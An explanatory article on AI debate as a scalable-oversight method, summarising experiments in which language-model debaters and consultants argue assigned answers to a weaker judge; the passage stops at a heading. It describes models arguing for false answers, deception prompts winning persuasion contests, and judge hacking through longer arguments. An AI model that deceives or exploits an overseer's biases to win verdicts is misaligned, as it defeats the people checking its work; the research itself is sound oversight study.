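# How judge accuracy in language-model debate changes as debaters become more persuasive

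## What do these experiments measure, and why might persuasion help a judge?

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise an AI system that knows more, or reasons better, than whoever checks its work. Two large language models (LLMs, the kind of program behind chatbots) argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a less able model, reads the argument and picks an answer. Researchers hope the debate brings out things the judge couldn't have found alone. Since 2023, several research groups have run debates like this on questions whose answers they already know. Some deliberately made the debaters more persuasive to see whether the judge then got more or fewer answers right.

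Something like debate is needed because of how companies now train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training pushes the first model toward outputs that score well. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues argued in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that when raters can't, RLHF trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Replacing the human raters with a model doesn't obviously solve it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes human labels as expensive and machine labels as brittle.

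### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by how hard they are to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks. They can't perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. Still other tasks produce answers with flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out these flaws, but its criticism might also be flawed, as might any criticism of that criticism. They propose having two competing agents raise this whole chain of objections.

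"AI Safety via Debate" describes a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks as the winner the agent who said the most useful true things. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements and been wrong, so the debate has to continue until neither agent can say anything that would change the judge's mind.

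The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues presented this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. The claim is also about very good players. The researchers hoped that at every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own), both agents would tell the truth as convincingly as possible. So when a judge catches a clumsy liar, or an honest debater loses through clumsiness, the result is only weak evidence for or against the claim.

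The idea has some mathematical support. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, and the judge can only add, subtract and test one number at a time. Alice states the total for the whole range and for its lower half, which also fixes her figure for the upper half. If her overall total is false, her figure for at least one half must be false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and Bob again points to the bad part, until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. The judge does almost no work, and Alice can win only by giving the right total at the start. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect play, a judge restricted to quick computations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. With only one debater, the same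 judge can settle only questions in NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues called these results analogies, since human arguments don't split as neatly as ranges of numbers do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a known problem, in which an argument is so tangled that the honest opponent can't find the false step.

Irving and colleagues also ran one small experiment on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program trained to recognise a digit from a few of its pixels. With six pixels picked at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when two players who could see the whole picture took turns revealing the six pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. Both gains were much smaller when the liar didn't have to name its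 false digit in advance, with accuracy at 74.4% for six pixels and 59.7% for four. The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that let players reveal only inked pixels, so an honest player could never show that a spot was blank where an 8 would have ink. The experiment is a toy, but it suggests that the honest player's success depends on what kind of evidence it can show the judge.

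### Debate, consultancy and direct answering

In 2018 language models were too weak to debate, so tests with them came later, and most of these use reading comprehension. In an invented example, a science fiction story has an engineer named Maren who vents the air from the cargo hold, and the question is why she does it. The correct answer, A, is that she wants to smother a fire, and the wrong answer, B, is that she wants to force the captain to turn back. The judge hasn't read the story and has no access to it.

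In direct answering, the judge picks A or B without hearing from anyone. When the judge can't see the story, accuracy should be close to a coin flip. Michael and colleagues asked their judges for a probability before each debate began, and in 91% of debates it lay between 45% and 55%. This baseline matters more when the judge might already know something, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measures each judge's accuracy before the debate to separate what the debate added from what the judge already knew.

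In consultancy, one model argues for one answer and the judge, usually after asking it some questions, decides whether to accept it. In most studies the model has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A consultant assigned answer B might quote a real line from the story in which Maren thinks that the captain will have to turn the ship now. The judge can ask whether anything was wrong in the hold, and the consultant can reply with another real but useless quotation.

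In debate, a second model argues for A at the same time and can quote the line about smoke coming from behind the crates. The judge then has both lines and has to decide which one explains what Maren did.

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which the model's answers carry no information about the truth until the judge investigates. The model argues for the wrong answer half the time, which gives the judge the same starting odds as in debate. This is a harsh baseline, since real models aren't wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the model picks the answer it argues for. When given this choice, the consultant in Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden text. Open consultancy is probably closer to daily life. *Human-LLM Deliberation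 as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy.

In the setup with Maren's story, the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues recommended this as a stand-in for debaters that think better than the judge, since no system was then better than people at most tasks. They described it as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Most of the early tests take their stories from QuALITY, a collection of long texts with multiple-choice questions. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time got right and that fewer than half got right with 45 seconds to look at the text. The stories are about 7,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) long, and a simple program marks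 a debater's quotation as verified if it matches the text exactly. Without that check, a debater arguing for answer B could invent a different story and the judge could not tell.

In a skill gap, by contrast, the judge and the debaters see the same material, but the judge is the weaker reasoner. The information gap in Maren's story would become a skill gap if the judge could read the whole story but were a small model that loses track of long texts. To study skill gaps, researchers use questions in mathematics, logic or science. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Geoffrey Irving asked in what way the debaters know more than the judge. Results for one kind of gap don't automatically carry over to another.

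These experiments also differ from the 2018 game in how debaters get their answers. In the original, each agent chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. In most later tests, the researchers assign the answers. Irving and colleagues did the same in their digit experiment, reasoning that if an honest player beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy and training should find it. But a model that argues for an assigned wrong answer isn't necessarily lying. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) objects that lying requires believing the claim to be false, and that a debater who sincerely believes the wrong answer might defend it as well as its opponent defends the right one. If so, these tests measure how well false answers fare against true ones, which overlaps only partly with how well deception fares.

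### From win rates to accuracy

These experiments measure two things that are easily confused. Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge reaches the correct answer. Persuasiveness is how often a debater wins the judge's verdict.

Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues have each pair of debaters argue every question twice, swapping sides, and average the two win rates. If a debater wins 80% of the time when it defends correct answers and 30% when it defends incorrect ones, its persuasiveness against that opponent is 55%. It counts as the more persuasive of the two because this is above one half. The calculation doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. Later work, such as *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), uses the same measures.

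To compare many debaters at once, Khan and colleagues turned win rates into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If two debaters have ratings E1 and E2, the expected win rate of the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400))

A lead of 400 points corresponds to a predicted win rate of about 91%, or ten wins for every loss. The 55% debater above has a lead of about 35 points. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so the researchers set one model at zero and choose the other ratings to make predicted win rates match the observed ones as closely as possible. The ratings come from cross-play, meaning debates between different models or different versions of one model.

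The next step does need the answer key. It treats each debater as two players, one that always argues for correct answers and one that always argues for incorrect answers, and rates them separately. The debater's truth advantage, A, is the first rating minus the second. If A is 100, the debater is rated 100 points higher when it argues for correct answers.

Now put a model up against a copy of itself, which is self-play. One copy has the correct answer and plays at the higher rating, and the other plays at the lower one. The judge is right exactly when the first copy wins, so the Elo formula gives

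judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400))

When the truth advantage A is 0, the judge is right 50% of the time. Accuracy rises to 64% when A is 100 and 76% when A is 200. It doesn't depend on the debater's overall rating, so a strong pair and a weak pair with the same truth advantage leave the judge equally accurate.

The formula is an idealisation because it uses a single truth advantage, which can differ a lot from question to question. If A were 0 on half the questions and 400 on the other half, accuracy would be about 70%, compared with 76% for a steady 200. The researchers therefore measure accuracy directly, by running self-play debates and counting the judge's correct answers. The formula also applies only to evenly matched debaters, since a stronger model arguing for the wrong answer can cancel the whole advantage. Consultancy, which has no opponent to rate, follows a different rule.

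Still, the formula makes it clear what has to happen for persuasion to help. Take a model with a rating of 50 for correct answers and −50 for incorrect ones, and suppose that some method of improvement raises its average rating by 150 points. That could happen in several ways (the numbers are invented):

| Change in the debater | Rating, correct answers | Rating, incorrect answers | Truth advantage | Judge accuracy in self-play |
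|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | −50 | 100 | 64% |
| Gains equally on both sides | 200 | 100 | 100 | 64% |
| Gains more on correct answers | 250 | 50 | 200 | 76% |
| Gains more on incorrect answers | 150 | 150 | 0 | 50% |

All three improved debaters have the same average rating, so someone who saw only their win rates couldn't tell them apart. On questions that nobody can answer, win rates are all anyone would see. Persuasion helps the judge only if it strengthens a debater's case for true answers more than its case for false ones, and the definition of persuasiveness doesn't guarantee that.

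More persuasive debaters could plausibly help a judge, because a lie has to fit with everything around it. Irving and colleagues tried an informal game in which the judge couldn't see a photograph of a cat, and imagined an honest player pointing to the cat's green eye. A liar who claims the animal is a dog has to explain the green, perhaps as a blade of grass, and then explain why there is no green just above or below it. A more skilled honest player should be better at finding details that are hard to explain away, and a more skilled liar can't remove them. The smoke in Maren's story, for example, stays in the text however well the other side argues.

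The same paper also lists several decent reasons to doubt this. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion, so a debater's best strategy may be to tell them what they want to hear. The paper also concedes that training a superhuman AI to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive. Its answer is that the opponent is meant to expose the deception, but this only restates the central claim, which has to be tested by experiment.

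Judge accuracy can be high even when debate isn't helping the judge. Companies train their chatbots to be honest, and Khan and colleagues found that models told to defend a wrong answer sometimes concede. The judge will then be right every time, but that isn't evidence that debate works. Partly for this reason, Khan and colleagues advise developers to tune debaters for their persuasiveness ratings, not for judge accuracy.

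### Two ways to make a debater more persuasive

Best-of-N sampling is the way to make a debater more persuasive that takes less compute, and it doesn't change the debater model itself. The debater writes N versions of its next argument, and another model scores how convincing each one is and keeps the best. Khan and colleagues used N as high as 32. Their scorer is usually the same model as the judge and, like the judge, can't see the story. It reads each candidate next to a dummy reply in which the opponent only insists that its own answer is best. The candidate's score is the probability that the scorer gives to the debater's side.

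Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model argues many debates, each verdict is used as a reward or a penalty, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that winning kinds of argument become more common. This is much closer to the 2018 proposal. Kenton and colleagues point out that the theory predicts accurate supervision only after training against the judge has converged, and they use best-of-N as a substitute for that training. The substitute is limited because best-of-N can only choose among things the model would already say, while a trained debater can develop new habits. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) is a recent attempt to train debaters with reinforcement learning, using a weaker model as the judge.

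Either method can also lead to judge hacking, which means winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Khan and colleagues noticed that model judges prefer longer arguments, even when those are worse, so they limited debaters to 150 words a turn. Without the limit, a debater could raise its rating by padding, which is a mild case of judge hacking. Padding works about as well for a false answer as for a true one, so it would raise both ratings without making the judge any better at finding out why Maren vented the hold.

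## Do judges get more accurate when both debaters become more persuasive?

Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate on reading-comprehension questions when both debaters were more persuasive. The researchers built 20 debaters of different skill, rated them by how often they won a judge's verdict, and had each one debate a copy of itself. The judge picked the correct answer more often when the debaters had higher ratings. The strength of this evidence depends mostly on why some debaters were better than others and on what the judge could check.

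### What the judge saw

Each question in QuALITY has four possible answers. Khan and colleagues kept the correct answer and the wrong answer that human readers had rated most tempting. They used only science fiction, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, so that judges couldn't rely on what they knew about the real world.

Each debate lasted three rounds. In each round the two debaters wrote at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. They were instructed to give some background on the story, then attack the opponent's case, then defend their own. Before each argument, a debater wrote private notes. For GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model in the study, these notes raised the rating more than any other change to the instructions. Each argument had to be 70 to 150 words long, so the judge read at most 900 words about a story of perhaps 5,000.

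In one transcript that Khan and colleagues published from their trial with human judges, the debaters argue about what part Teena plays in a hike with her neighbour, a boy named Eddie. The correct answer is that the two of them look for uranium, find none and eat lunch. The wrong answer is that Eddie teaches her about isotopes during the hike. The debater with the wrong answer quoted a long passage in which Eddie explains how scientists make elements radioactive. Its opponent correctly replied that Eddie gives this explanation later, over dinner, and quoted Teena's mother asking him for it. A judge who heard only the first debater would have had a hard time finding that out.

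The program that checks quotations ignores differences in punctuation and capital letters. The judge is instructed to trust only the quotations that the program labels as verified. At first, accuracy stayed the same when the researchers relabeled verified quotations as unverified in the transcripts, which meant that the judge was ignoring the labels. They made the instructions stricter and repeated the test on 150 questions. This time, accuracy rose when they relabeled the wrong side's quotations as unverified and fell when they relabeled the right side's.

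With GPT-4-Turbo in every role, and with each debater choosing the best of 16 candidate arguments, the judge was right 76% of the time. Direct answering gave 48% and consultancy gave 54%. A judge that could read the story got 92.5%. Khan and colleagues express the benefit as the share of the possible improvement that debate delivers:

(debate accuracy − direct accuracy) / (accuracy with the story − direct accuracy)

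Here that is (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 60%. Debate beat consultancy both on the small set of questions that the human judges also answered and on a set of 400 questions.

An outside rerun supports this part of the result. Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, ran the published code on 40 questions, again with GPT-4-Turbo in every role but without selecting among candidate arguments. The judge got 40% right alone, 82.5% after a debate and 85% when it read the story. The debate figure is higher than Khan and colleagues' 76%, although these debaters should have been less persuasive. With 40 questions the standard error is about six points, so the two results don't conflict much. A sample this size can show that debate beats guessing, but measuring the effect of a moderate gain in persuasiveness requires many debaters and many more questions.

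### The tournament and the self-play test

Khan and colleagues made their 20 debaters from four base models: seven from OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, five from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, seven from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and one from Anthropic's Claude 1.3. Within each family, the debaters got different amounts of help writing arguments. Some got none, and others used best-of-N sampling.

A few debaters used critique-and-refinement, in which another model that can read the story writes several criticisms of a draft, a scoring model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites its argument in response. This made debaters more persuasive than they were without help, but less so than best-of-N with the same number of model calls. Khan and colleagues suggest that picking a good argument is easier than writing a useful criticism of a weak one.

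The debaters then played a Swiss-style tournament of 40 matches over four rounds, in which each debater met opponents with similar records. Each match covered 291 questions, with the debaters swapping sides, and GPT-4-Turbo judged. The Elo scale was set so that Claude 2.1 without any help was rated 0. Averaged over the judges tested, the ratings were 141 for GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, 79 for Claude 2.1 with best-of-4, and −60 for GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16.

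Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. This matches the third row of the table in the previous section, where a debater gains more on correct answers than on incorrect ones.

After the tournament, each debater argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, with GPT-4-Turbo again as the judge. The judge's accuracy rose with the debater's tournament rating, and the correlation was strong. Because the ratings came from wins alone, without an answer key, a developer who doesn't know the right answers could also tune a debater to win and hope that accuracy follows.

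By the formula in the previous section, 76% accuracy in self-play corresponds to a truth advantage of about 200 points. The gap in overall rating between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both with best-of-16, was 201 points. So GPT-4-Turbo gained about as much from arguing for the correct answer as from being a stronger debater than GPT-3.5-Turbo. The comparison is rough because the formula is an idealisation and the overall ratings are averages over several judges.

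### Why some debaters were better than others

Khan and colleagues report that the best predictor of a debater's persuasiveness was its base model, so the 20 debaters on the rising line aren't 20 independent observations. The table lists some of the matches, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. "Plain" means a debater with no help, and the last column converts each win rate into the rating lead that would produce it. This conversion treats each match separately, while the published ratings fit all 40 matches at once.

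| Winner | Loser | Win rate | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-32 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-8 | 81.9% | 262 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, plain | 77.4% | 214 |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-4 | Claude 2.1, plain | 59.9% | 70 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, plain | Claude 2.1, plain | 58.2% | 57 |
| Claude 2.1, plain | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 | 57.7% | 54 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-4 | 53.4% | 24 |
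| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-32 | 50.5% | 3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-8 | 50.4% | 3 |

Adding up three of these leads puts plain GPT-4-Turbo about 325 points above plain GPT-3.5-Turbo, more than best-of-N added to any model in the table. But only two of the 40 matches put a GPT-3.5-Turbo debater directly against a GPT-4-Turbo debater, so the gap between the two families depends heavily on their matches against Claude.

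Comparing base models doesn't isolate the effect of persuasiveness, because a better model is better at many things. GPT-4-Turbo presumably reads long stories more accurately than GPT-3.5-Turbo and finds the relevant passage more often. If judges did better with GPT-4-Turbo debaters, the cause could be this better reading, and the debaters' persuasiveness might be a by-product of it. That would still be good news, since future models will presumably read better too. But it wouldn't show that making a given model more persuasive, as debate training would, makes the judge more accurate.

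Best-of-N sampling is a closer test of whether persuasiveness itself improves judge accuracy, because the model stays the same and only the selection changes. When Khan and colleagues plotted only the best-of-N debaters from Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, judge accuracy still rose with win rate. This seems to be the study's best evidence that more persuasive debaters lead judges to more truthful answers, but it comes from only a handful of debaters.

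The best-of-N result also weakens the worry that the truth advantage only reflects a trained reluctance to defend false answers. When Khan and colleagues gave the debater on the wrong side tips on being deceptive, judge accuracy went up, usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the wrong answer. They went back to identical instructions for both sides. If reluctance explained the whole advantage, best-of-N should have shrunk it, because a candidate argument that contains such an admission would score badly and the debater would discard it. Scores also varied more among the candidate arguments for wrong answers than among those for right ones, so selection had more room to improve the wrong side's arguments. Judge accuracy still rose. Khan and colleagues rightly list the honesty of their models as a limitation, since a model that wanted to mislead the judge might write much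 better candidates to select from.

Khan and colleagues report that GPT-4-Turbo's skill stopped rising beyond best-of-16, and suspect that the higher randomness setting they used for best-of-32 made the arguments too varied. The head-to-head results suggest that its skill had nearly stopped rising by best-of-8. The experiment therefore covers only a small increase in persuasiveness for the strongest model, which is the one most like the debaters that people worry about.

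*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, by a separate team, also held the base model fixed but changed only its instructions. It started from 35 prompts that each describe a debating strategy, in seven families such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. In each generation, the prompts competed in debates over QuALITY stories, the worse half of each family dropped out, and a language model wrote variations on the survivors. After 20 generations with a small model (7 billion parameters), the correlation between a prompt's rating and the judge's accuracy on test questions was 0.892.

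That correlation is strong, but the test was weak. The run used ten questions and included a family of deliberately inept prompts, for which the procedure keeps the losers and drops the winners. Very bad debaters at one end of the line will raise the correlation even if persuasiveness and accuracy have little relation among the competent ones. In another run, on 100 questions, deception prompts had overtaken rationality prompts by the last two generations. A judge could still be accurate with such debaters, but one would hope that a persuasion contest wouldn't favor deception.

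The team also compared selecting prompts that won debates with selecting pairs of prompts that led the judge to the correct answer, which requires an answer key. The prompts selected for winning did as well or better on new questions, and their accuracy dropped less between the questions used for selection and the new ones, by up to 13.94%. If this holds up on larger sets of questions, rewarding wins may sacrifice little accuracy compared with rewarding correct answers directly, at least when debaters improve only through better prompts.

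Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks and found that stronger debaters led to only slightly higher judge accuracy. This relation was clearer on tasks where a text was hidden from the judge.

### Does the gain depend on the judge?

Best-of-N sampling makes a debater more persuasive to the model that scores its arguments. In the main experiments, GPT-4-Turbo was both the scorer and the judge. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Base to choose the arguments and kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the judge was less accurate and the relation between debater skill and judge accuracy was weaker.

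Khan and colleagues attribute this to the two models' different preferences, since an argument that convinces one may not convince the other. But GPT-4-Base was probably also a worse scorer. It hadn't gone through the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and in a related test it always chose whichever answer came first. The experiment can't distinguish a scorer with different preferences from one whose scores depend little on the arguments. The researchers add that they reused the tournament ratings for these debaters, although a debater's skill may change when a different model picks its arguments.

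The rankings also suggest that some of what best-of-N adds is skill at persuading one particular judge. Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 ranked fourth of the 20 debaters when GPT-4-Turbo judged, seventh when Claude 2.1 judged and eighth when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. It did best when the judge was the same model as its scorer, and it gained no similar advantage when the judge was Claude 2.1.

Khan and colleagues point out, however, that judge accuracy rose with debater rating for all three judges. This is the main defence of the result, and a decent one, since neither Claude 2.1 nor GPT-3.5-Turbo helped choose any arguments. But all three judges read the same tournament transcripts, so their agreement shows only that the trend doesn't depend on a quirk of GPT-4-Turbo as a judge. A fresh set of debates, with debaters tuned to a different judge, might not give the same trend.

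The size of the effect depended heavily on the judge. Of the three judges, GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate at every level of debater skill and separated good debaters from bad ones most sharply. When GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-8 debated GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32, the weaker debater won 18% of the time with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 25% with Claude 2.1 and 30% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The gain from persuasion depends on the judge's ability to tell better arguments from worse ones, so a poor enough judge should get little or nothing from better debaters.

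### What else wins a verdict

Model judges favor some qualities in an argument that have little to do with whether it is right. Length is the clearest example, and the reason for the word limits. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo and Claude debaters to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words and ran a small tournament on the 291 questions. Ratings rose notably with length. In their earlier work, debaters who rewrote an argument after criticism tended to make it longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a higher win rate came from a better argument or from more words.

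The researchers also found that judges sometimes change their verdict when the two answers swap places, GPT-3.5-Turbo most often. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes gave contradictory verdicts on the same arguments, each with more than 98% confidence. The researchers ran every judgement in both orders and averaged the results, which removes the effect of order from the overall accuracy but doesn't make the judge better at evaluating arguments. Some of the judge's mistakes seem to be random. With the debaters unchanged, taking the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo added four percentage points to its accuracy in debate, cutting its errors by about a fifth. Showing it four examples of judged debates added about six points.

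The word limits and swapped orders deal with the biases Khan and colleagues knew about. A tournament would reward any remaining bias as it rewarded length, and the rating wouldn't reveal it.

Longer debates didn't help either. The researchers ran debates of up to six rounds, and model judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate in later rounds, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy dropped significantly after the second. Khan and colleagues used three rounds because a debater needs at least that many to make a case, attack the other side's and answer an attack. In the theory behind debate, extra rounds should expose lies, so it's a little awkward that they didn't help these judges.

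Khan and colleagues infer from the flat accuracy that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive in later rounds. This doesn't fit well with the scores GPT-4-Turbo gave to candidate arguments, which fell with each round for wrong answers and rose for right ones. One possible reason is that the scorer reads each new argument beside a dummy reply, while the judge reads it beside a real one. An honest debater's arguments may therefore score higher each round but still fail to answer what the actual opponent said.

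### Quotations against prose

The transcripts suggest that persuasion favoured the truth because, in these debates, becoming more persuasive largely meant getting better at finding evidence in the story. The story usually has more good evidence for the right answer than for the wrong one. Stronger debaters used more verified quotations, and longer ones, while weaker debaters repeated themselves more and invented or garbled more of their quotations. Best-of-N and critique-and-refinement both raised the number of verified quotations, whichever base model they were applied to.

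This was partly by design. The researchers instructed both the judge and the scorer not to trust unverified quotations, so when a debater picked the most convincing of 16 arguments, it picked the one that best satisfied a reader with those instructions. If the judge had kept ignoring the labels that marked quotations as verified or unverified, as it did at first, the same selection might have favoured confident fabrications.

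Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by comparing three versions of the debate. In the standard version, debaters can use both arguments and quotations that the judge can check. The other two versions allowed only arguments or only quotations. All three used GPT-4-Turbo debaters with best-of-16 and a GPT-4-Turbo judge.

Judge accuracy was lowest when judges saw only the debaters' arguments, since a debater with the wrong answer can then lie more easily. It was highest when judges saw only quotations, and much higher than in the standard version, which includes both. So the arguments helped the debater with the wrong answer even when verified quotations accompanied them. The researchers kept the arguments because people find them easier to read and because they are closer to how people would use these models.

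The debate about Teena shows how this can happen. By the last round, the debater with the wrong answer had no line from the story that put the isotope lesson on the hike. It argued instead that Eddie teaches Teena throughout the story, so the timing of one dinner conversation didn't matter. If the debaters could only quote the story, it couldn't make this argument, leaving only a passage about isotopes and another that places the lesson at dinner. The honest debater would lose much less, because the story supports its answer.

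In the standard version, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but the judges would have been more accurate still if neither debater had been able to argue. This complicates the idea that persuasion helps judges. The judge seems to benefit from the debaters competing over which passages to show it. Their arguments about those passages reduced its accuracy on balance, at least with this judge and these debaters.

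Khan and colleagues ran this test at only one level of persuasiveness, however, so it shows how accurate judges were with and without quotations but not how accuracy changed as debaters improved. Without verified quotations, accuracy might stay flat or fall as debaters got better at inventing a consistent false story. A strong honest debater might still expose the invention by finding contradictions in it. To settle this, the 20 debaters would have to repeat the tournament without the quotation tool.

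Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to cases where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. They expect that debates about mathematics or physics would need other tools, such as simulators or experimental data, and they note that a strong model may know things it can't cite and that no tool can easily check. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* repeats a related objection from earlier work, that verified quotations and private access to the text limit how fully experiments on QuALITY can test the advantages that theory predicts for debate. The test with quotations alone partly supports that objection. In the 2018 proposal, the opponent is supposed to catch false statements, but here a simple text search catches the crudest ones before the opponent writes anything.

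## Why does a more persuasive single advocate make the judge less accurate?

In a debate, each side looks for passages the other would rather leave out. A consultant has no opponent, so the judge sees only the passages the consultant chooses and has to find the gaps by asking questions. Khan and colleagues improved their consultants with the same methods as their debaters, but more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, the opposite of the result for debaters. Much of this drop in accuracy follows from how accuracy works with a single advocate.

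### The arithmetic of one advocate

The judge is correct when it accepts a consultant who is right or rejects one who is wrong, and it meets each kind half the time. Let R be the judge's acceptance rate when the consultant is right, and W its acceptance rate when the consultant is wrong. Then

consultancy accuracy = (R + 1 − W) / 2

The judge's accuracy is 50% plus half the gap between R, the share of right answers it accepts, and W, the share of wrong answers it accepts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge accepts 85% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones. Its accuracy is (85 + 45) / 2, or 65%. If a more persuasive consultant raises these rates to 95% and 87%, accuracy falls to 54%, because the gap has shrunk from 30 points to 8. If the judge accepted everything, its accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing at random.

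A high acceptance rate also limits how accurate the judge can be. The improved consultant wins 91% of the time on average. Even if the judge accepted all of the consultant's right answers, it would still accept 82% of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 59%.

A more persuasive consultant can make the judge less accurate even if its Elo rating rises equally on both sides. If we model the judge's scepticism as an opponent with a fixed Elo rating, adding 300 points to the consultant's rating raises its win rate from 85% to 97% when it argues for the right answer, and from 55% to 87% when it argues for the wrong one. Accuracy falls from 65% to 55% because the right side was already winning most of the time and had little room to improve. In a debate between two copies of a model, an equal gain on both sides leaves accuracy unchanged.

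Debate avoids this because the two sides argue for different answers and even a gullible judge can accept only one. Akbir Khan, the study's lead author, said in a forum discussion that he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A non-expert judge might accept either argument alone, but in a debate it has to choose between them.

A more persuasive advocate doesn't always make the judge less accurate in consultancy. A suspicious judge who accepts 40% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones is correct 60% of the time, and better arguments could raise that figure if they mostly persuaded the judge to accept more right answers. Persuasion becomes a problem when the judge already believes most of what the advocate says.

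### What happened to the consultants

Khan and colleagues gave the consultant the same stories and quotation checker as the debaters. Each of its arguments could run to 300 words, twice a debater's limit, so the judge read up to 900 words in either setup. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant between rounds. With best-of-16 sampling, the judge was 54% accurate, only six points better than when it answered alone. That was about 13% of the possible improvement, while debate achieved 60% of it.

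The researchers then varied N, the number of candidate arguments. As N rose, judges' acceptance of wrong answers increased more than their acceptance of right answers, so accuracy fell. Across a larger set of consultants, some of which used critique-and-refinement, judges were also less accurate when the consultant had a higher win rate. The line that Khan and colleagues drew through these results includes an extra point, 50% accuracy at a 100% win rate, which is true by definition but was not measured, so the line's slope comes partly from that definition.

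More capable judges were clearly more accurate in debate but hardly any more accurate in consultancy. Taking the majority of several verdicts raised accuracy by four points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. That drop is too small to mean much on 400 questions, but the lack of a gain suggests that the consultant misleads the judge consistently, because majority voting removes only random mistakes.

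In consultancies of up to six rounds, accuracy rose with the number of rounds of questioning, but in debate it didn't. Both right and wrong consultants became less persuasive as the rounds went on. Khan and colleagues suspect that asking more questions makes the judge less deferential. The judge then accepts less overall, which leaves room for a wider gap between R and W. This is the reverse of what happens when a consultant becomes more persuasive.

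### Why did the wrong side gain more?

Khan and colleagues suggest that the cause is the models' training. RLHF has already made chatbots good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones, so optimisation improves their arguments for incorrect answers more, by giving them a chance to try deceptive approaches. The study has no experiment that isolates this conjectured cause. The natural test would use "helpful-only" models, which developers train to follow instructions but not to refuse or to be honest. Khan wrote in a forum reply that no lab offered them such a model, and that the untuned version of GPT-4 was very bad at following instructions.

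Some indirect evidence supports the conjecture. In one case, rewording a small part of the instructions led the consultant to concede on an extra 3% of the questions. Best-of-N would discard most of these concessions, and this alone would make the judge accept wrong answers more often.

But the debaters were the same models with the same training, and best-of-N increased their truth advantage. If optimisation mainly made the models more deceptive, it should have helped the wrong side in debate too. Perhaps it did, and the opponent exposed the deception. Or perhaps the right consultants were close to the ceiling, as in the example with 300 extra points, and the wrong ones weren't. That would produce the published pattern even if the models became no more deceptive. If the honesty training is responsible, a future model that is already a skilled liar would start with a smaller gap and gain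 less from best-of-N. If the ceiling is responsible, any sufficiently persuasive consultant will badly mislead a trusting judge.

### Was the judge too trusting?

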